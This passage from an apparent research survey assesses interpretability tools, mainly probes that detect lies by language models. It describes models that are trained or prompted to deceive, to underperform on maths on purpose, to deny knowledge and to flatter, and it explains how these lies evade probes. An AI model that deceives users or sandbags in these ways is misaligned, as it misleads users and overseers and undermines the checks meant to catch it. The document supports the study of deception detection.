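The editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so the floor is 0.5. Measured from that floor, the frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain, although its raw score is 77% as high. On a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored just 0.51, so it means very little that the random versions came close to it there.

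The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds and can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below $10^{-315}$ that a given concept's direction lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions, but this covers only exact matches. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a concept perpendicular to that point, whereas the nearest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach about 0.1. The decoder's editing scores fit this explanation. They fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68 as the researchers raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, and the score was 0.56 with comparable random directions that could not move at all.

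Sparse probing has a different weakness as a test of the dictionary directions: it uses only the encoder's output. One of the controls in Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, is an SAE whose decoder directions have been shuffled, so that every item is paired with the wrong direction. Shuffling after training cannot change a probing score. The good probing result with a frozen decoder is therefore less surprising than it looks, because the encoder was trained as usual. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better test, and it kept $(0.64-0.5)/(0.72-0.5)$, or a little over 60%, of the gain over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that much of this comes from the number of items, because among tens of thousands, some will match almost any concept by chance.

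A benchmark may also be too noisy to show a real loss. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and found that two single-run scores for one-item probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although averaging three runs reduces the noise. At some settings, two other benchmarks in the same suite gave an SAE worse scores the longer it trained, so a removal experiment that used one of them could make the untrained version look like the better tool.

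Korznikov and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE on the activations and counted how many of the true directions appeared in each dictionary. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones.

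The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. TopK keeps a fixed number of items for every activation, which Korznikov and colleagues think leaves training less room to find a different solution. On real activations, though, TopK SAEs with frozen parts again performed almost as well as fully trained ones, so TopK's success may be limited to the artificial data.

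The artificial data show that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. The frozen versions support a similar but weaker conclusion about the other scores. Nobody thinks randomly generated directions are the model's concepts, so if an SAE with such directions scores 0.69 on probing, a trained SAE's score of 0.72 is poor evidence that its directions are. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. But these scores don't support an auditor's reading of the dictionary as an inventory of what the model is thinking about.

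### Randomising the model instead

We can also leave the tool intact and remove what it is supposed to detect. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such models have no learned concepts to find. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE for interpretability. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. On the smallest, the trained version had a clearer lead.

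In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a fresh random input every time it appeared, and interpretability fell to near chance. This suggests that the scores in the randomised models came from each word having the same starting vector wherever it occurred, which random layers do not erase. If an input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ holds their strengths, most of them zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, the same sparse sum with new directions. An SAE could thus find features that respond to particular words, which are real patterns in the text but not something the model had computed.

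Other researchers mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. One reply in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that items responding to a single word are the easiest to describe, so an SAE full of them will score well. The thread also quotes a 2023 check by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-word items there too, but could not make sense of most of the others, and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would give them.

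Heap and colleagues' own data support this. They measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the items were becoming more abstract, while in random models most items stayed tied to one word or a few. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The critics and the defenders therefore agree that the average interpretability score does not distinguish concepts from words, so a high score was never good evidence that an SAE had found concepts.

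Passing this kind of check would not have established the claim either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparently meaningful activity in a dead salmon that had been shown photographs of people. The paper recommends routinely running interpretability methods on randomised networks, but calls this a low bar. A method can do better on a trained network than on a random one and still support several incompatible explanations of what the trained one is doing.

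### Eye movements in trauma therapy

Unlike people testing probes, psychotherapy researchers can run the removal experiment on the outcome they care about. In 1989, Francine Shapiro introduced eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR), a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient recalls a distressing memory while following the therapist's moving finger with their eyes. Shapiro thought the eye movements helped the patient process the memory. Sceptics thought the benefit came from facing the memory in a safe setting, as in older exposure therapies. In a dismantling trial, some patients get the full treatment and others get the same sessions without the eye movements.

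Davidson and Parker pooled the available studies in 2001 and found that EMDR helped patients compared with no treatment, but that the eye movements added no significant benefit. Lee and Cuijpers did find a benefit from the eye movements in 2013. In 15 clinical trials, eye movements improved the outcome by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put the average patient who had them ahead of about 66% of those who did not. In 11 laboratory experiments on distressing memories, the effect was 0.74 standard deviations.

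Small trials can easily produce this kind of disagreement. A trial needs about 93 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41. The 26 studies that Lee and Cuijpers pooled had 849 participants, an average of about 33 per study. A finding of no difference in a single trial of that size is weak evidence that the eye movements do nothing.

Even if the eye movements do help, Shapiro's explanation may be wrong. A rival theory is that any demanding task competes with the memory for attention and makes it less vivid. If so, a control group that taps its fingers instead of moving its eyes may get the same benefit, and the trial will make the eye movements look useless when they aren't. PCA is a misleading control for CCS in the same way.

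A therapist deciding whether to offer EMDR doesn't need to resolve much of this dispute. The trials measured symptoms in people with traumatic memories, so if patients improve just as much with their eyes still, the treatment is useful whether or not Shapiro's theory is right. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with PCA only on ordinary questions, so their comparison doesn't show that either method is useful for detecting lies.

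## Building cases where the claim and its rivals disagree

We can find out what a tool responds to by using the same tool on new test data. If a truth probe might be tracking some other property, a *rival* to truth, we collect cases where truth and the rival would give opposite scores and see which one the probe's scores match. A removal experiment can't show this because it changes the tool and not the data.

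Testing cases where the claim and its rivals disagree would have exposed the invented probe that detects popular opinion. No number of ordinary trivia questions could distinguish it from a probe that tracks truth, but a hundred questions that most people get wrong would. The truth probe would get about 95 of them right, and the popular-opinion probe would get none.

### Finding a rival and reversing it

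Anything besides truth that predicts the labels in the training or test data is a possible rival. An easy way to check a rival is to use it as a detector and score it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Lies* with part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies told by language models. In these lies, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when it does know it. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags denials, without reading any activations, therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.916. A probe with a similar score on these lies may have learned only to detect denials.

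The next step is to build cases in which the rival predicts the wrong label. A simple model helps in reading the result. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $r$ be 1 or −1 in the same way for the rival, and suppose that the probe's score is

$$s = a\,t + b\,r + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the rival always agrees with truth, the average scores of true and false statements differ by $2(a+b)$. If it always disagrees, they differ by $2(a-b)$. The AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,(a+b))$ in the one case and $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,(a-b))$ in the other, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

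| Weight on truth ($a$) | Weight on rival ($b$) | AUROC, rival agrees | AUROC, rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All five probes look equally good on ordinary data. On the reversed data, an AUROC near 0 means the probe follows the rival. An AUROC of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the two influences may cancel out or the probe may respond to neither. A high score shows truth outweighs the rival, but the rival may still have some influence. With less noise (a standard deviation of 0.3), the probe in the second row would score 0.99 on the reversed data, even though a third of its weight is on the rival.

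Sometimes it is easier to hold the rival explanation constant. Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies consisting of exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest, and a probe can't tell them apart by their wording. But the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, so even a random direction may separate them somewhat. Among 1,000 random directions, the top 2.5% scored above 0.733. Three directions that the researchers had derived from deceptive and honest role-play scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions. A direction built from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer scored 0.793. It also beat the random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

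### Random words and a critic called Alice

Farquhar and colleagues instead made the rival random, so that it agreed with the correct answer about half the time, and scored each probe against both the correct answers and the rival. In their simplest experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the reviews and "Shed" to the others. Then they trained CCS, PCA and k-means (a method that sorts points into clusters) on activations from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

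Without the extra words, all three methods classified the reviews well. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while PCA and k-means sorted the texts into Banana and Shed with high accuracy. CCS gave mixed results. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number predicted the random word with 100% accuracy. This shows that training can arrive at an arbitrary rule, which Theorem 1 had left open.

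*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for how a method based on contrast pairs can detect the extra word, even though both texts in a pair end with the same one. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". The normalisation in CCS subtracts the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts over the whole dataset. If that difference varies slightly between the Banana texts and the Shed texts, the subtraction leaves a remainder with opposite signs for the two words, which a probe can use.

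To reduce this distraction, they sort the pairs into clusters by average activation and normalise each cluster separately. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on the reviews from 0.53 to 0.77 and PCA's from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. So the distraction can be partly fixed without first identifying the feature that causes it.

In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompt. They described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and chose at random whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the actual sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her view several times.

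This result could mean that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues give a simpler possible explanation in a footnote. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once for Alice's view and once as the proposed answer. A probe that checks only whether the two words match will favour "positive" whenever Alice says "positive", so it makes the same predictions as a probe that tracks her opinion. One could distinguish the two by expressing her view without either word, for example by writing that she walked out halfway through the film. The original experiment refutes the claim that the probes track the sentiment of the review, but doesn't establish what they track instead.

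Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B. CCS reached an accuracy of only 0.56 on the reviews, but few of the probes matched Alice's opinion. Someone who had scored the probes only against the correct answers might have wrongly attributed the low accuracy to her opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version in which Alice's opinion was implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt included worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. A probe has no repeated word to match here, but it could still get this result by avoiding the option labelled "Company". The result is also fragile. PCA and k-means mostly answered correctly, as did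 all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

The last of these experiments varied only the wording of the instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt said to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and also when it attributed the answers to a careful professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Mistral-7B. The accuracy of PCA rose from 0.66 to 0.79 with either of the longer prompts, but a probe trained on labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts. The information seems to have been equally available each time, and the wording changed how prominent it was. This suggests that the instructions didn't help by making the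 model work harder on the question and so giving it more knowledge to detect.

### Characters who get the facts wrong

These experiments all concern probes trained without labels. Most current lie detectors are trained with labels, which should keep a probe from settling on an arbitrary feature but don't help against a rival that agrees with them throughout the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used characters with false beliefs to test eight probes trained with labels in earlier work.

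Von Klinski and colleagues wrote short system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) for 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts could describe the character but not tell the model how to answer. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly.

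They also define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe the statement. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the character would believe it. By the usual definition, a model that has fully taken on the role of a flat-earther might not be lying.

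Most of the probes do well when each answer stays with the prompt that produced it (the "on-policy" condition). But every true answer here follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. The probes could also be tracking the model's own probabilities, since the true answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs on average.

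The researchers removed the clue in the prompt by placing both answers after the character's prompt. For example, the flat-earther's prompt now came before both the flat-earther's answer and the assistant's correct one. This also reversed the predictions of two rivals, because the true answer was out of character and less likely than the false one.

A separate test isolated compliance with instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and says to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer is 13 in round brackets, which breaks the rule, and the false one is 11 in square brackets, which follows it. Other items require round brackets, so a simple preference for one kind of bracket can't explain the results. For Llama 3.3 70B, some of the AUROCs were:

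| Probe | On-policy | Shared character prompt | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The RepE probe was trained only on true scientific facts, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The two classes differed only in that instruction, which helps explain why the probe does no better than chance when both answers follow the same prompt.

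Did-You-Lie, from Cooney and colleagues, adds the question "Did you lie?" after the model's answer and reads the activations at the reply. A model playing a flat-earther might well treat the statement that the Earth is round as the lie. If so, the probe may still be tracking beliefs despite its score of 0.328, but the beliefs would be the character's. This would be a failure by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, but not necessarily by the usual one.

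Artificial text alone can't explain why the probes fail the shared-prompt test, which attributes to the model text it would not have produced. When the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, which also makes one of them unnatural, Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 and RepE 0.819.

DolusChat's results are harder to interpret. Its training data pair a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, which removes the cue that confounded RepE. But the truthful reply repeats information from the system prompt and the dishonest one contradicts it, so agreement with the prompt still predicts the label. This fits the probe's score of 0.032 on the compliance test. Yet the probe scores 0.901 with the shared character prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. "Compliance" seems to cover several things, and a model may represent obeying a formatting rule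 very differently from staying in character. The compliance score also depends on the model, with 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B.

A probe that tracks compliance can still be useful where lying means disobeying. If a company has told its model to be honest, a lie breaks that instruction and the probe may catch it. But if the operator has told the model to mislead customers, the lies are the compliant answers, and the same probe may rate them as more honest than the truth. Good results on data from the first case support using the probe there whether it tracks compliance or truth, but they support using it in the second case only if it tracks truth.

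### Evidence for a real truth signal

These failures don't show that models lack an internal record of truth. Each probe may have found a mixture of truth and a rival because its training data didn't separate the two. Some researchers have tried to build training data that does, starting with negated statements.

A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" can succeed by checking whether Paris and France belong together. In "The city of Paris is not in France" the two still belong together, but the statement is false. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that an earlier truth probe failed on negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure by writing the activations for a statement as approximately

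$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ is meant to represent truth in general. The product $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without the "not", so $t_P$ corresponds to the belong-together rival. In affirmative statements $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are always equal, so training a probe only on those statements can't separate the two directions.

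Bürger and colleagues estimated the directions $t_G$ and $t_P$ from affirmative and negated statements together and tested them on held-out topics. The AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while along $t_P$ it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction, $t_G$, also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", though the training data contained neither. A detector built on these directions reached 94% accuracy both on simple facts and on lies that the models produced themselves. A probe that only checked for associated words seems unlikely to produce these results.

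Von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, extended the idea to compliance with a new probe. They supplemented ordinary true and false statements with questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, and instructed the models to always answer "No". The training data include both answers, and "Yes" is labeled honest because it is correct. The models assigned more than 99% probability to "No", the false but compliant answer, so in these examples the true answer is neither the compliant one nor the likely one.

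A similar probe trained without the added questions scored 0.885 with the shared character prompt and 0.105 on the compliance test. Adding such questions on the same topics raised these scores to 0.975 and 1.000. Thus, a probe trained on bare instructions to say yes or no learned something that carried over to full sentences by a flat-earther.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a probe's failure in a new setting doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because training on one setting may not find it. They propose that models contain directions of varying generality, some that work for almost all kinds of truth and others that work for just one. Their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they mostly failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree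 with a user, and on a dataset in which the user expects false statements. One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

To show that narrow directions also exist, Ying and colleagues removed the more general ones from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes worked in their own settings but performed near chance elsewhere. The combined probe's success is weaker evidence for the general end of the spectrum, because that probe was tested on the same kinds of data it was trained on. The researchers warn that a new type of deception could still evade a broadly trained detector.

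The two papers also label honesty differently. In the dataset where the user expects falsehoods, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a *true* statement counts as a lie because it violates that expectation. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, at least partly because it learned to rank true statements low. Von Klinski and colleagues instead label a true answer honest even if the instructions called for a false one. A probe can't match both labels for the same answer, so the two papers don't provide evidence for the same general direction.

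### How far the signal reaches

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) suggests that truth directions are less universal than Bürger and colleagues' title implies. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four small models, whereas Bürger and colleagues had concentrated on one layer per model. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were already almost perfect on such statements at layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. They worked on both kinds only from the middle layers onwards.

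The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ dominated in the early layers, and the general direction $t_G$ dominated in later ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used for a similar model, each explained about a third of the truth-related variation. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing. This doesn't undermine the general direction, which became stronger in later layers. But near-perfect accuracy on a simple test isn't enough to identify which layer contains it.

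Probes transfer less well to harder questions. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on these, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did much worse on problems with two operations and worse still on those with three.

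A defender of truth probes could say that a probe for belief should fail when the model hasn't worked out the answer, because it then has no belief. The score of 0.82 suggests that the model had worked out a good deal, but this is unclear because Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's own answers. Either way, success on city locations doesn't justify using the probe on statements that take several steps to check.

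Poulis and colleagues found that instructions also matter. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the directions they found for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without it, and some probes trained on one format did much worse on the other. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

A reversal can also appear suddenly as a model becomes more deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer allies truthfully and deceive opponents. In one series of training runs, a truth probe still had an AUROC of 1.000 when the model lied to opponents in 53% of trials. The score first dropped below 1.000 when the rate of lying reached 94% to 99%, depending on the run. In several other cases where the model always lied to opponents, the AUROC was 0.000, but the probe scored 0.970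 on one Mistral-7B model that also always lied to them. Probe results from a model that lies half the time may therefore be a poor guide to results from one that always lies.

### What passing a test rules out

If a probe passes a reversed test, it can't mainly be tracking the rival in that test, at least in those data. It may still be tracking a rival that nobody has tested.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether deception probes might only be measuring a model's uncertainty about its next word. Lying takes people mental effort, so one might expect a lying model to be less certain. The researchers removed everything in the activations that was linearly related to this uncertainty. In 12 tests, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0038 and stayed at 0.985 or above, which is strong evidence against this rival explanation. The researchers still concluded that the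 probes appeared to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter replies.

Von Klinski and colleagues had the same problem with Did-You-Lie on Gemma 4. Besides compliance, they ran two other reversed tests. One used a game that rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more likely than the true one. The other introduced a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, and left the model free to disagree. Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all three, with AUROCs of 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for the character's belief and 0.990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the on-policy answers, but 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

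Someone who ran only the three tests would have concluded that the probe was sound. Von Klinski and colleagues take the result as a sign that they have not found all the rivals. Stating privately that a character holds a belief may affect the model much less than having it play the character, so the belief test may not have reversed the rival that matters.

The new probe's perfect scores are not very surprising, as the researchers acknowledge. It was trained on examples where truth conflicts with compliance and likelihood, so a probe that fits them is almost bound to pass tests built the same way. The compliance score confirms that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the probe has found truth.

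The shared-prompt score is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters. But that test reverses the same two rivals, so it too favours a probe trained against them. Results also vary between characters. On Gemma 3, the new probe averaged 0.900 with the shared prompt but only 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge of well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with its knowledge of the real one.

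Even a perfect AUROC doesn't show that a probe will flag the right answers. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe that ranked denials of hazardous knowledge well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues average their character-test scores over 15 separate rankings, so a probe could score well and still need a different threshold for each character.

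Nobody can test every rival, so it makes sense to start with those most likely to diverge from truth in the intended use. A company that checks answers given under one fixed system prompt can worry less that its probe detects differences between prompts. But if that prompt tells the model to promote the company's products, the company should first test the probe on true statements that make the products look bad.

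## Scoring the tool when the right answers are in doubt

Whether a lie detector should flag a model that is playing a flat-earther depends on whether the model, while playing the part, believes that the Earth is flat. Better test data won't settle this, because researchers can score a detector only on statements they have already sorted into lies and honest statements. To sort them, they have to know what the model believes, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

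Wrong labels can also make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose researchers ask a model to play a dishonest salesman and label 100 of its false claims as lies. The model knows that 80 of the claims are false, but it has sincerely adopted the salesman's view and believes the other 20. A detector that responds to a conflict between belief and statement flags the 80, while one that responds to the sales persona flags all 100. If the honest statements in the test come from ordinary prompts, neither detector flags any of them. The persona detector then gets a perfect score because it has learned the researchers' labelling rule, and the detector that works is marked as missing 20% of the lies.

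### Three ways a label can be wrong

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this lack of trustworthy examples is the main thing holding the field back. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. This is narrower than lying, but most of their objections apply to both.

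Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a dog that whines to be let out may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be responding only to the name. To find out, one would have to change the circumstances, for instance by having the dog's owner look sceptical and watching whether the dog tries something else.

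A model may also be writing fiction. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions describing its ramrod posture and assured him that all was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that the model took the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person behind such prompts, it often said AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. This is only suggestive, because asking about a prompt's origin may raise doubts the model didn't have while answering.

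They found a stranger case with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. The user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then said it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal that. Gemma may have been refusing in the closest way the instructions allowed. Or it may have been trying to deceive the user but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer.

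Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. After the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The instruction to "pretend" to be Qwen was also much easier to reverse, so obedience alone doesn't explain the difference. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be mislabelling something the model believes.

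We can often work out what an animal believes from its behavior because we have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and in a conversation nearly all of its behavior consists of making more statements.

### Workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem. They think that all are worth pursuing and that none is enough alone.

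| Workaround | What it gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Examples are easier to collect | Someone must still establish that the model knew |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets labelled honest |
| Train a known belief into the model | The researcher chose the belief | Checking that the training worked raises the same questions |
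| Study deception that arises in real use | Actions can contradict words | There are more rival explanations for each case |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | They might | Nobody can confirm it without genuine examples |

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work the first of these takes. Wang and colleagues trained a Claude model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. To find out whether the model knew its wrong answers were wrong, they had it write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. They call their evidence significant but not definitive, which seems fair.

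Labels can also change on review. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first labelled an answer a lie if it contradicted what the same model had said under neutral questioning. They then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information about how each arose, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

### Models whose beliefs somebody checked

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by building models whose beliefs they could check. They began with the easier case of prompted lying, using the test set described earlier, which pairs trivia questions with instructions to be honest or to lie. They ran it on 31 models that anyone can download, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

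They compared four detectors, two of which are the Goldowsky-Dill and Did-You-Lie probes. The third looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions asked after the suspect statement. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning and answer but not the system prompt. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

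To study trained lying, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some "know" that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing it. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics posed in English, invent citations about AI safety, or flatter anyone who seems to work at Anthropic. They trained each model to discuss its secret openly in its written reasoning and deny it in its answer. In the tests, they discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

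A model might have learned to recite such reasoning without holding the belief, so they also tested two kinds of organism on tasks unlike their training. One task was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a secret about gender used the trained belief in 60% of such cases when built on the older Qwen and 78% when built on the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. These results make it more plausible that the models hold the beliefs, though a researcher who doubts written reasoning in general could still object to the 94% figure.

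The table gives median scores on prompted lies and on the organisms' lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
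| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At its chosen threshold, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was little better than guessing on the trained models. But its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest answers, so part of the failure was due to the threshold. The coding error that inflated this probe's original catch rate (96% instead of 73.2%) also affected the threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging over the answer's tokens, but the released code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across many harmless answers, so the intended 1% false-alarm rate didn't apply to whole answers.

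Cooney and colleagues tested whether training a model to lie hides the lie from probes. They put the secret about the user's gender in an ordinary Qwen model's system prompt, without any training. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so both fail on this kind of secret whether it comes from training or from the prompt. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, so its drop on the trained version seems to come from the training. This comparison covers only one behaviour and one base model.

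The judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's lies come with reasoning that reveals its belief, and a judge catches 80% of those and none of the rest. It would catch 40% of all the lies but score 80% on a test that included only the lies with revealing reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, the judge scored only 0.53.

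Any test of this kind can include only lies that the researchers had some way to detect, since they had to label them. Cooney and colleagues say it isn't known whether such lies are also easier to catch by other means. If they are, even the probes' low scores may overstate how well they detect lies.

### Lies of a kind the probe has not seen

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, varies both what the model lies about and why. In some settings the prompt tells the model to lie. In others the model feigns ignorance of something dangerous, gives a wrong answer to a user with harmful plans, or describes itself falsely. The benchmark also includes models trained to keep a secret. To label lies, the researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly without pressure, and if it answers consistently, they count a later contradiction of that answer as a lie. They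 found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many settings.

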